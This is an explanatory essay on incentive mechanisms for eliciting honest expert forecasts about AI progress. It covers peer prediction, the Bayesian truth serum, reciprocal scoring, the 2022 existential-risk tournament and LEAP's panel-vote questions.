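The panel must be large, because in a small one the actual share giving each answer depends heavily on luck and on each expert's own answer. Lehmann points out that checking a prediction that one reviewer in 16 will accept a paper against the actual share takes at least 16 reviews. The panel size needed to guarantee honesty also depends on the prior, which the organiser doesn't know.

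The experts must share a common prior. Suppose everyone else initially gives strong evidence a 50% chance, but one expert gives it less than 30%. Even after a favourable signal, she thinks the evidence is probably weak. She therefore expects "favourable" to be less common than predicted and earns more by answering "unfavourable". The organiser can check for this problem, because under a common prior, experts who give the same answer should also make the same prediction. Lehmann found no study that had reported such a check.

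Each answer must also correspond to exactly one signal. If experts who give an event a 55% chance and experts who give it a 95% chance both answer "yes", they will probably predict different shares of yes answers. The formula treats them as one group, and the proof no longer applies to them.

### Agreeing on an empty answer

Even if all these conditions hold, honesty is only an equilibrium. It is the best policy for an expert who thinks her colleagues are honest, but other patterns of behaviour can also be equilibria. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, point out that under the original method everyone may give the same fixed answer whatever their signals, and that honesty typically isn't the best-paid equilibrium.

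In the two-state model, if all the experts say "favourable", each receives a Brier penalty of only 0.18. If one of them honestly reported an unfavourable signal instead, the organiser would give her a forecast of 42% and her penalty would be 0.58² = 0.34. Experts with unfavourable signals therefore have an incentive to keep saying "favourable", and the organiser learns nothing about the capability.

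Under the truth serum, experts who all say "favourable" and all predict 100% get zero on both scores. Honest experts in the two-state model expect a total score of 0.069 × (1 − α), which is above zero if α is below 1 and zero if α is 1. However, the scores don't depend on what the answers mean. If every expert with a favourable signal said "unfavourable" and vice versa, and all of them adjusted their predictions to match, they would get the same scores as if they had all been honest. That would take a good deal of coordination, so a panel of AI experts seems unlikely to do it by accident.

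Miller and colleagues suggest that an organiser can make collusion harder by waiting until all the reports are in before choosing at random whose report to use for scoring whom. They also propose subtracting another rater's score from each rater's payment, so that the payments add up to zero and the raters cannot all gain by colluding.

It is harder to stop experts from coordinating on something that is easy to observe. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) describes essay graders who can judge either an essay's quality or its writing style. Graders get a favourable impression of a good essay's quality 70% of the time and of a bad essay's quality 30% of the time. For writing style the figures are 90% and 10%, so two graders who look only at the writing agree 82% of the time, compared with 58% for quality. If they all report on the writing while the organiser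 uses the forecasts for quality, their average Brier penalty falls from 0.24 to 0.21, so they earn more for less work. AI experts could do something similar by judging a model from its headline benchmark score instead of testing it themselves.

### Rules for smaller panels

In 2012, Witkowski and Parkes devised a version of the truth serum that works with as few as three experts when there are only two possible answers. Suppose the experts are Ann, Beth and Carol. The organiser takes Beth's prediction and raises it by, say, 10 percentage points if Ann answers "favourable", or lowers it by 10 points if she answers "unfavourable". He then scores the adjusted prediction against Carol's answer and pays Ann according to that score.

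If Ann and Beth both have favourable signals, Beth predicts a 58% chance that Carol will answer "favourable". The true chance is about 64%, because two favourable signals are stronger evidence than one. Ann's honest answer moves the prediction to 68%, with an expected Brier penalty of 0.233, while a lie would move it to 48%, with a penalty of 0.256. If Beth's signal is unfavourable instead, she predicts 42% while the true chance is 50%, so Ann again does better by answering "favourable", which raises the prediction. Ann also earns a separate score for her own prediction.

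Lehmann describes later versions that handle more than two answers, or that drop the assumption of a common prior and penalise experts whose predictions are inconsistent with their answers. Most of these improvements make the rules harder to explain.

Choice-matching, which Cvitanić and colleagues proposed in 2019, is meant to be easier to understand. Each expert answers the question that nobody can check, along with a second, checkable question. Her payment combines her own score on the second question with the average score of the other experts who gave the same answer to the first. She therefore wants to join the group whose members she expects to do best on the second question.

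That second question can be how the panel will answer. In the two-state model, an expert with a favourable signal thinks the best prediction is that 58% will answer "favourable", and everyone in the "favourable" group will predict the same. She expects that prediction to have a squared error of 0.034. The "unfavourable" group will predict 42%, for which she expects a squared error of 0.059. If the organiser weights her own score and her group's equally, her expected penalty is 0.034 if she answers honestly and 0.046 if she joins the "unfavourable" group.

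A survey team could instead use a near-term benchmark as the second question. It might ask whether AI will outperform top professionals by 2030, and how long a software task the best model will complete by next December. This works only if experts who disagree about 2030 also expect different benchmark results. If optimists and sceptics expect the same result but disagree about what it implies for other occupations, neither group has a reason to answer the 2030 question honestly.

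Choosing a suitable pair of questions is hard in practice. Zawojska and Krawczyk (2022) asked residents of Warsaw what they would pay for new solar panels, and paired this with a question about donations to reforestation. According to Lehmann, only 54% of participants thought that people who would pay more for solar panels would also give more for trees, and 25% thought the opposite. Choice-matching raised the amounts participants said they would pay, but nobody knows whether their answers were more honest. Participants also reported understanding the task less well.

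Bayesian markets and peer betting have simpler rules. The organiser announces a share, such as 50%, and an expert who answers "yes" is in effect betting that more than that share of the panel will do the same. If the payment is the difference between the actual and announced shares, an expert in the two-state model with a favourable signal expects to gain 8 points by answering "yes" and to lose 8 by answering "no". But the organiser has to know the prior fairly well, because the announced share must be between 42% and 58%. The rule also handles only yes-or-no answers.

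### Grouping probabilities and dates

The truth serum works on categories, but experts usually forecast AI capabilities with probabilities or dates. If 100 experts each name a different month, every answer has a share of 1%, which gives the formula almost no information. The survey team therefore has to group the possible answers into categories before asking experts to predict how common each one will be.

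For example, the team might ask when AI will first outperform top professionals in every non-physical occupation, with four periods to choose from. The shares in this table are invented.

| Answer | Actual share | Geometric mean of predicted shares | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 10% | 20% | −0.69 |
| 2031–2040 | 35% | 40% | −0.13 |
| 2041–2060 | 30% | 25% | +0.18 |
| After 2060 or never | 25% | 12% | +0.73 |

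The most common answer scores slightly below zero because experts expected it to be even more common. The highest-scoring answer is "after 2060 or never", which only a quarter of the panel chose. The team could use the same method for probabilities by asking each expert whether she puts the chance by 2030 below 10%, between 10% and 30%, between 30% and 60%, or above 60%.

Narrow categories preserve more of what experts think but make the scores noisier. With 100 experts, chance alone typically moves each answer's share by about 4 percentage points (17% of its value) if there are four equally popular answers, and by 3 points (30%) if there are ten. Since the score depends on a ratio, a 30% swing changes it by about 0.3, which is as large as the whole difference between honesty and lying in the two-state model.

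Forecasts near the boundary between two categories cause a different problem. An expert who expects the threshold to be reached in 2040 and one who expects it in 2041 give different answers, and the formula treats their disagreement as no smaller than one between 2031 and never. Miller and colleagues proved that an organiser can get raters to honestly choose the category that contains their opinion when a product is either good or bad. The organiser does this by using a squared-error score and equal-width categories for the probability that the product is good. They left more complicated cases open. Their proof relies on the closest available forecast always having the best expected squared-error score. This is not always true of the logarithmic score, on which the truth serum is based.

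If even one expert predicts that nobody will say "by 2030", the geometric mean of the predictions for that answer is zero, and anyone who gives it earns an infinite score. The team can prevent this by setting a minimum prediction of, say, 1% for each answer.

### What the answers reveal

If the conditions hold and the experts play the honest equilibrium, the team learns the true distribution of the experts' answers. In the invented example, it would know that 10% of the panel really expect the threshold by 2030 and that 25% expect it after 2060 or never. It would also have each expert's honest prediction of those shares. It would not know how opinions vary within a category, and it would know how confident each expert is only if the answers were ranges of probability.

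Honest answers can still be wrong. Kong and Schoenebeck give the example of asking which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the correct answer is Maine. If everyone answers honestly, the organiser learns what people believe, but paying them for honesty does not correct those beliefs. Comparing each answer's actual share of responses with its predicted share may point to a better answer, known as the surprisingly popular answer.

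Kong and Schoenebeck also worry that people who know the answer is Maine will say Florida if their pay depends on agreeing with less informed peers. They propose asking better-informed respondents to predict what the less informed will say. They assume that someone who knows the answer is Maine also knows that most people will guess Florida.

### Tests of peer prediction

Miller and colleagues had argued that raters would probably settle on honesty, since they can rarely communicate and many people prefer to tell the truth. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested this with nearly 2,000 online workers. Each player pretended to be a child who had received a sweet from one of two types of house. One type gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both otherwise gave out gummy bears. Players saw their own sweet and then told a clown which kind it was. The clown paid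 them by comparing their claims.

Groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds under one of four payment rules. Each player received $1 plus her average payment per round.

| Payment rule | Expected pay per round if all are honest | Pay per round if all name the same sweet | Games that ended with everyone honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on M&M's pays best | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 5% at most |
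| Agreement on either sweet pays the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | Under 4% |
| Complete agreement is unstable | $0.90 | $0.80 | None |
| Complete agreement pays badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | None |

Under the rule that favoured M&M's, the share of games in which everyone always claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%. When both sweets paid the same, 36% of games ended with everyone claiming gummy bears, which were slightly more common. The other two rules largely prevented players from all naming the same sweet but didn't make them honest. When complete agreement was unstable, more than half of players answered almost at random. In a comparison group that earned a flat $0.90 a round, two thirds of players told the truth every round.

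The flat-fee players also played alone and never saw anyone else's claims, so part of the difference may come from playing with others rather than from the payment rule. Gao and colleagues tested a generalisation of the original method in which everyone knows the prior, so their results don't show how people respond to the truth serum. But they suggest that removing the profit from collusion is not enough to make people honest if the rule is hard to follow.

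Results for the truth serum look better. In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to flip coins and roll dice in private and report the results. Workers earned more for reporting heads and high numbers, so they had a reason to lie. The researchers could measure dishonesty across the group because they knew how often a fair coin lands heads. The researchers told some workers that an algorithm from MIT could detect truthful answers and that the top third would receive a $0.50 bonus. These workers exaggerated less than the control group. Showing workers their scores during the task made little further difference.

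However, the formula itself can hardly explain the improvement. A worker who flips heads learns nothing about anyone else's coin. If everyone is honest, about half the answers will be heads and everyone will predict that, so heads and tails both earn an expected score of zero. The workers were probably responding to the claim that the algorithm could tell whether they were lying.

Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and finds that most tests of the truth serum actually test this method. It often works well. In a study by Weaver and Prelec (2013), people who had to give real money donated 44% of their earnings, while people who only said what they would give claimed 77%. People who answered the same hypothetical question but believed honesty would pay claimed 47%. The effect was weaker in a study by Barrage and Lee (2010), in which students voted on whether to fund a public good. The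 share in favour was 40% when the vote was real, 81% when it was hypothetical, and 66% when it was hypothetical but the researchers said honesty would pay.

The claim that honest answers earn the highest expected reward may also be false, since it depends on the other respondents and on all the theory's assumptions. Lehmann mentions at least one study in which honest respondents did not maximise their expected rewards. A panel of AI experts, some of whom know the literature on scoring rules, might be harder to convince of this claim than online workers.

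Weaver and Prelec also ran an experiment that provides some evidence about the formula. Participants said which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. They were not told that honesty would be rewarded, but they saw their scores after each question. They claimed to recognise fewer invented names as the survey went on, so they seem to have learned from the scores.

Few tests involve forecasts. Garcin and Faltings (*Swissnoise*, 2014) compared peer-prediction payments on an online polling platform with prediction markets, where people trade contracts whose value depends on the outcome. They report that the two performed similarly. Mandal and colleagues (2020) tried to test peer prediction for long-term forecasting, but Lehmann considers the results unconvincing because participants in every group did worse than random guessing.

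A 2025 study by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee looks more relevant to experts, because participants had to work for their information. They tried to identify the right one of two boxes of marbles, and could draw a marble from that box each time they completed an extra, unpaid task. The researchers explained the payments in full but gave no hint that honesty was the best strategy. People who could bet on the correct box did the most extra tasks, followed by the peer-betting group and then those on a flat fee. Participants who put in more effort also guessed more accurately. In a second experiment, peer betting raised the number of people who admitted breaking safety guidance on infectious disease by 10%, but left participants less sure that they understood the task. A separate 2025 study tested a Bayesian market, which has very similar rules, and found no effect on honesty.

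Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend using these mechanisms yet, mainly because respondents rarely understand them. This problem matters less for a survey of AI experts who have no reason to lie. The more useful finding for such a survey, which so far comes mostly from an experiment with marbles, is that peer-based payments can lead people to gather more information before they answer.

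## Paying forecasters to match another group's median

Reciprocal scoring pays each forecaster more the closer her forecast is to the median forecast of another group. It is much simpler than the Bayesian truth serum, which needs a fixed list of answers and a formula that few respondents understand. Reciprocal scoring works for probabilities, dates and quantities, and the organiser doesn't need to know what the forecasters believed beforehand.

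Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* for questions that will stay open for decades or can never be resolved, such as how many deaths a policy would have prevented. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong track records and splits them into two groups. Forecasters can discuss the questions within their own group but can't communicate with the other. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median, and their pay depends on the squared distance between their prediction and that median. If the median is 30%, a prediction of 35% has a squared error of 25, and a prediction of 45% has a squared error of 225.

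This method resembles a contest that John Maynard Keynes described in 1936, in which newspaper readers win by choosing the faces that most other readers will choose. A reader can win without an opinion about the faces. Karger and colleagues try to avoid this problem by choosing a target group that is likely to be right. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, an Astral Codex Ten post, argues that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer becomes a Schelling point, meaning an answer people can settle on without communicating because each expects the others to pick it.

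### Anna, Bob and Charlie

Other answers can also become the one everyone expects. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a large prize if all three give the same forecast and nothing otherwise.

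This game has three simple equilibria: everyone says zero, everyone says 100 million, or everyone says 500 million. In each case, a forecaster who changed her answer alone would lose the prize. The organiser can't tell whether the forecasters have settled on the careful answer, because he doesn't know what it is.

Karger and colleagues remove two of the equilibria by assuming that Anna always does the work. Bob and Charlie know that the tournament includes at least one such person, though they needn't know who. They also believe that anyone who investigates the question properly will reach the same answer. Since Anna will say 500 million whatever the others do, Bob and Charlie can win only by doing the modelling and saying 500 million too. Karger and colleagues add that the argument holds for any number of forecasters.

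However, the argument depends on the all-or-nothing prize. For real tournaments, Karger and colleagues recommend paying by squared distance from the other team's median, and one diligent forecaster can't move a median. Suppose there are two teams of 12, and Anna forecasts 500 million while everyone else forecasts 100 million. Both medians are 100 million, so the other 23 forecasters are already giving the answer that pays best, and only Anna loses money. To remove the lazy equilibrium, most of a team would have to be diligent.

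Anna would have more influence if the organiser used the average. Her answer would raise her team's average above 100 million, so the other team would do best to raise their forecasts to match. Her own teammates would then have to raise theirs, and this would continue until everyone said 500 million. Karger and colleagues chose the median to prevent a few outliers from affecting the result, but it also prevents a few diligent forecasters from doing so.

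Even with the all-or-nothing prize, Bob has no reason to work if he expects Charlie not to, because he will win nothing either way.

### Bias, private information, laziness and collusion

Karger and colleagues discuss several reasons why forecasters might not report their beliefs, one of which is that a forecaster may expect the other group to be biased. If she thinks they are too optimistic about pandemics, she can earn more by reporting a lower risk than she believes. Karger and colleagues reply that this stops being profitable when the other group has strong forecasting records, and they point out that superforecasters have been well calibrated on many kinds of question. The reply is convincing for questions like those on which the group earned its records. It is weaker for AI capabilities in 2050, because nobody has a record of forecasting AI that far ahead, and an AI researcher could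 reasonably believe that skilled generalists are wrong about her field.

A forecaster who has information that the other group lacks, such as an article in a language that few people read, would also earn more by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. With a team of 12, the chance is 28%. Even when someone finds it, she has to persuade enough teammates to move the median.

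To discourage laziness, Karger and colleagues suggest recruiting people who care about their reputations, requiring everyone to contribute visibly to team discussions, and giving prizes for well-argued explanations. These measures reward work that other people can see, so they don't depend on the scoring rule.

Finally, two friends on different teams could agree on their answers and skip the research. The organiser can make this harder by keeping the teams anonymous, monitoring how forecasters reason, using more than two teams, or scoring each forecaster against randomly chosen members of other teams.

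### When forecasters shade their answers

Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical model in which forecasters care about the truth as well as the prize. A forecaster who reports f loses α(f − truth)² for being wrong and π(f − others' forecast)² for being far from the others, where α is how much she cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize. Her best report is

(α × her estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the others' forecast) / (α + π).

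In their model, each forecaster has no idea of the answer before doing her own research, and that research is equally likely to put her estimate too high or too low. Her finding is therefore her best estimate of both the truth and what the others will say, so she reports it honestly. A larger prize gives her more reason to research carefully, because better research brings her closer to the others as well as to the truth.

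The two estimates differ when forecasters start with a shared view. In the two-state model from earlier sections, an expert with a favourable signal puts the probability of strong evidence at 70%. If the evidence is strong, most of a large panel will also have favourable signals, and the median of their honest reports will be 70%. Otherwise, it will be 30%. She therefore expects a median of 58%, and reports 58% if she cares only about the prize. An expert with an unfavourable signal reports 42%. But if the experts realise that their colleagues are reasoning in the same way, they will move closer and closer to 50%, until everyone reports it.

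Caring about the truth prevents the reports from meeting completely. The table shows the equilibrium for different values of π and α.

| How much the prize matters compared with the truth | Report with a favourable signal | Report with an unfavourable signal |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 70% | 30% |
| Equally | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Four times as much | 56% | 44% |
| Only the prize matters | 50% | 50% |

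A bigger prize may therefore lead forecasters to do better research, but it also hides more of their disagreement. Public information can similarly make their reports more alike.

Paying by absolute error would make honesty an equilibrium in this example, because 70% is the other group's most likely median, but it doesn't work in general. If the shared prior puts only a 20% chance on strong evidence, an expert with a favourable signal believes 37% but thinks the other group's median is more likely to be about 10%, so under absolute error she would report 10%.

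### A test on short-term questions

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions with known outcomes. In early June 2021, they asked online participants to forecast ten quantities for June 30, including COVID-19 cases in New York, vaccinations in India, the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. They excluded some participants, mostly for failing attention checks, rushing their answers or making illogical forecasts, which left 1,284.

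Each participant received $5 and had a chance to win one of five $100 bonuses. The researchers told 423 participants that the bonuses would go to the forecasts closest to the actual outcomes, as measured by a Brier score. They told another 428 that the bonuses would go to the forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. The 433 people in the control group entered a lottery that did not depend on their forecasts. Seventeen superforecasters also answered the questions and competed for accuracy prizes.

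The main measure was the squared error of each participant's central forecast, averaged over the ten questions, so lower scores are better. Karger and colleagues standardised it so that zero is the control group's average and one unit is the control group's standard deviation.

| Group | Median error, central forecasts | Median error, all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
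| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier score | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On central forecasts, the reciprocal and Brier groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.40), and both did better than the control group (p = 0.001 for reciprocal scoring and p < 0.001 for Brier). The reciprocal group spent about as long on the survey as the Brier group, with medians of 44 and 41 minutes, and the control group's median was 37 minutes.

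The advantage over the control group is less clear in the average scores, which a few very bad forecasts can dominate. The averages were −0.12 for the reciprocal group, −0.18 for the Brier group and zero for the control group. A standard t-test on the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the difference between the reciprocal and control groups. The comparison that Karger and colleagues preregistered uses ranks, so extreme errors affect it less.

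The Brier group did better when the researchers counted all five percentiles participants gave (p = 0.03), but this may be weak evidence of better judgment. The measure adds up the squared distance between each percentile and the outcome, so it rewards narrow ranges and penalises even a well-judged 5th percentile for being far from the middle. The Brier group's median forecasts covered a narrower range than the reciprocal group's on eight of the ten questions, and the ranges were the same on the other two.

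A more important limitation is that the experiment didn't test mutual matching. Participants in the reciprocal group tried to match a panel of proven forecasters, rather than each other, and those forecasters were themselves competing to be accurate. The superforecasters had no reason to guess what anyone else would say, so the lazy equilibria in the example with Anna, Bob and Charlie could not arise. This makes the design easier to defend than one in which ordinary peers try to match each other.

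Participants in the reciprocal group weren't especially good at predicting the panel either. For new COVID-19 cases in India, the superforecasters' median was about 75,000, compared with about 122,000 in the reciprocal group and 118,000 in the Brier group. Most people probably took "match the superforecasters" to mean "be accurate", and forecast as they would have under a Brier score. That is good for an organiser who wants people to try hard. But an expert who thinks she knows how the target group is mistaken would answer differently under the two instructions.

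### Pandemic policies

In a second study, Karger and colleagues used mutual matching on questions that nobody could resolve. In the summer of 2020, they recruited two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records and asked how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. Each forecaster's bonus depended on how close her forecasts were to the other team's median.

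The forecasters had to assume that each policy took effect immediately. Otherwise, a forecaster who was asked to suppose that the government would require masks might infer that the pandemic had worsened, and forecast more deaths even if she thought masks saved lives.

The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected the most benefit from combining a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, and almost none in 2020 from a prize for developing a vaccine. Karger and colleagues treat this agreement as evidence that the forecasts are stable. However, the forecasters were trying to agree, and no comparison group had a different incentive. Both teams could also draw on the same published epidemiological models.

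The forecasts of total deaths show that such agreement can accompany large errors. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died that year by late September. These errors don't show that the ranking of policies was wrong, and Karger and colleagues found that later research supported parts of it. The evidence for stay-at-home orders was weaker than the ranking implied, although the orders studied were often less strict than those the forecasters ranked.

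After the tournament, 19 participants answered an anonymous survey about whether they had been honest. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. Asked for possible reasons, seven of the 19 said they had used their own team's median to predict the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Four had expected the other team to be biased, and three thought they had information that the other team lacked.

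Even among hand-picked forecasters, more than a third of respondents sometimes adjusted their answers away from what they believed. The adjustments were modest, but the survey can't show how much they reduced the spread of answers, because nobody recorded what the respondents actually believed.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed reciprocal scoring for forecasts about threats to humanity's survival, where feedback comes slowly or not at all. The Forecasting Research Institute used it in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other risks. They discussed the questions in teams over four stages and could win prizes for explanations that helped other people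 forecast better.

This tournament used a different form of reciprocal scoring from the pandemic study. Rose Hadshar explains in a post written with the institute that, for questions about years after 2030, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and the superforecasters would say. Their reciprocal score depended on how well they predicted the two groups' forecasts. A participant could therefore give 20% as her own probability of a catastrophe and predict a much lower figure for the superforecasters.

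The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. These are each group's median probabilities of AI causing such an event.

| Event and date | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
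| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was almost six times the superforecasters'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk, and that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The organisers had offered money for persuading others. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The extinction tournament*, the plan was for expert knowledge and forecasting skill to combine into good shared predictions, but this mostly didn't happen.

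Only 30 AI experts forecast the probability of catastrophe, so the 12% is a rough guide to what the field believed. The sample was also unusual, since about 42% of the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. All the forecasts predate the release of ChatGPT.

### Whether the groups understood each other

The experts' median was 12% and the superforecasters' was about 2%, but the evidence suggests that the two groups weren't fully aware of this gap. Hadshar reports that both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts, but superforecasters were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. She doesn't give the predicted medians, so it is unclear whether the typical expert expected the superforecasters to say 3% or 10%.

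The direction of the error is clearer for the participants most worried about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it, thinking their colleagues' views were closer to their own than they were.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence to support what they already believed, and did so more when they were unlikely to be proved wrong soon. The same people made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Overestimating agreement isn't necessarily irrational, since someone with a worrying private signal should expect others to have worrying signals too. But that explanation is less persuasive here because participants had many chances to learn what their colleagues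 thought during four months of discussion.

### Whether predicting others shows who is right

The participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts also gave lower probabilities of disaster. Hadshar compares all participants with the top 20% of each group by reciprocal score. Among superforecasters, the median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 1.82% for the top scorers and 2.13% overall. Among AI experts, it was 3% for the top scorers and 12% overall.

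If people who understand their colleagues also understand the world better, the lower figures deserve more weight. Hadshar mentions some evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this extends to 2100. The top group of AI experts contained only five people. She also points out that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, which may reflect how well they know each other, since they are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together.

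The link could also arise without anyone having special insight. Suppose two participants each assume that everyone agrees with them. One puts the chance of catastrophe at 40%, so she misses the superforecasters' median by about 38 percentage points and the experts' by 28. The other puts it at 0.1% and misses them by about 2 and 12 points. Judged by these errors, the sceptic looks much better at predicting other people's views, although both made the same mistake. The medians are so low that a forecast below both can miss either by at most 12 points, far less than a very high forecast can.

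Accuracy on questions that have since resolved has not settled the matter either. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk.

### Why the survey has to ask for both numbers

Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters for their beliefs about the target group, so it can hide their disagreement about the question itself. In the panel of 100 experts described earlier, half give a capability threshold a 5% chance and half give it 95%. If they all know that another group's median is 30%, and the survey team pays them to match it, they will all report 30%. The variance between their reports will then be zero, even though the variance between their beliefs is 0.2025.

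The opposite error is also possible. A hundred experts who all believe the probability is 20% may give widely different reports because they expect different medians from the other group. The survey team would then mistake uncertainty about the other group's answers for disagreement about AI.

The 2022 tournament avoided both errors by collecting participants' own forecasts separately, which is why the gap between 2.13% and 12% is visible. But it gave up the direct incentive for honesty that reciprocal scoring was supposed to provide. The payment encouraged participants to work out what others believed, and perhaps to think harder about AI. It didn't penalise an expert who exaggerated her own probability to make the risk seem more urgent, or a superforecaster who stayed close to his community's usual view.

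Choice-matching, which pairs the main question with a checkable one, could restore some of that incentive. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the Forecasting Research Institute notes that the tournament's experts and superforecasters agreed on many short-run questions despite disagreeing strongly about existential risk. Benchmark results for the next year or two would therefore have been a poor choice for the checkable question. Predictions of other people's forecasts look more promising, because those most worried about AI did expect different answers from their colleagues.

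## Questions settled by a later vote of the panel

A survey team can ask forecasters to predict how a panel will vote years later, once its members have seen how AI developed, whereas reciprocal scoring compares a forecast with what another group believes when the forecast is made. Panel-vote resolution, also called intersubjective resolution, works even for a capability threshold that is too vague to measure. The team describes the threshold, names a panel and a date, and scores each forecast against the panel's vote. If the date is fixed, forecasters also have no reason to favour the answer that would resolve sooner.

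A vote decides the entire outcome of LEAP's question about general AI progress, but some questions need a vote on only one point. In LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems, the institute that awards the prizes will report whether anyone has found a solution. If the solvers say that AI gave them substantial help, five mathematicians from the relevant field will vote on whether the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI.

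### LEAP's three scenarios for 2030

In the first LEAP survey, in summer 2025, Murphy and colleagues gave respondents long descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI capabilities by the end of 2030. The table shows some of the differences among them.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software work | AI handles about half of jobs that take an experienced person 8 hours | AI handles almost all jobs that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer outperforms AI |
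| Novels | Need heavy human rewriting | Publishable after normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer or Booker Prize |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Load one in any US home as fast as most people | Do the dishes in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

An ability counts only if AI can do the task reliably and for no more than a suitable professional would have earned in 2025 for the same time. It doesn't matter whether anyone uses AI for the task.

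The survey then asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress "as best matching the general level of AI progress" at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute will settle the question by asking the panel in December 2030, "Which scenario best matches the level of AI capabilities progress to date?"

On average, experts answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. In November 2025, the report said that the average expert saw "a 23% chance of the world most closely mirroring" the rapid scenario. Most readers would take this as the experts' own probability of rapid progress, but the survey hadn't asked for that.

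### A probability, a verdict and a share

Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the problem that month. Bouchard had already objected that some summaries left out the words "best matching". If AI barely improved by 2030, panelists would still have to choose the slow scenario, because it would be the closest of the three. The institute agreed to correct this.

Bouchard then pointed out that the answers didn't seem to be probabilities, and compared them to an election forecast. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win, and nobody could work out the 90% from the 55% alone.

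titotal, who writes on the same forum under that name, set out the error in detail. The main text of the report presented the 23% as the chance of rapid progress. A footnote described it as the chance that panelists would choose "rapid", but the survey had asked what share of them would do so. An expert who reasons perfectly can give a different answer to each of these questions.

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be rapid. She also thinks that the panel is fallible. There is a 90% chance that it will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance that it will do so if progress isn't. Her probability that the panel will choose "rapid" is

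0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36.

The result is above 23% even if she doesn't think the panel leans towards "rapid". With a 10% chance of error in either direction, it is 28%. When an outcome is unlikely, the panel has many more chances to report it wrongly than to miss it. Her two probabilities can match if she is certain that the panel will be right, or if the possible errors cancel out, as they do in the first example when she gives rapid progress a 67% chance. titotal writes that they can match only if she is certain.

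The expected share requires a separate calculation. titotal imagines a panel of 57, of whom the expert expects 49 to say "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 if it isn't. According to titotal, the institute scores this question by squared error, so her best answer is the average:

0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 = 21.3 panelists, or 37%.

Under absolute error, her best answer would be the median, which is 13 panelists, or 23%. titotal gives 20 panelists (35%) and 11 (20%) instead. Those figures fit an expert who expects 11 votes for "rapid" if progress isn't rapid, but the example and its footnote both use 13, a slip that doesn't affect the argument.

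In the corrected example, the expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She also sees a 23% chance that most panelists will say "rapid", because she expects a majority to say so only if progress is rapid. But she expects 37% of panelists, on average, to say "rapid".

### What an answer of 23% could mean

If q is an expert's probability of rapid progress, a is the share of panelists she expects to say "rapid" if it happens, and b is the share she expects to say so if it doesn't, her best answer under squared error is

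qa + (1 − q)b.

The survey collected only the total. These four imaginary experts would all have answered 23%.

| Her probability of rapid progress (q) | Share who will say "rapid" if it happens (a) | Share who will say "rapid" if it doesn't (b) | Her chance that most panelists will say "rapid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
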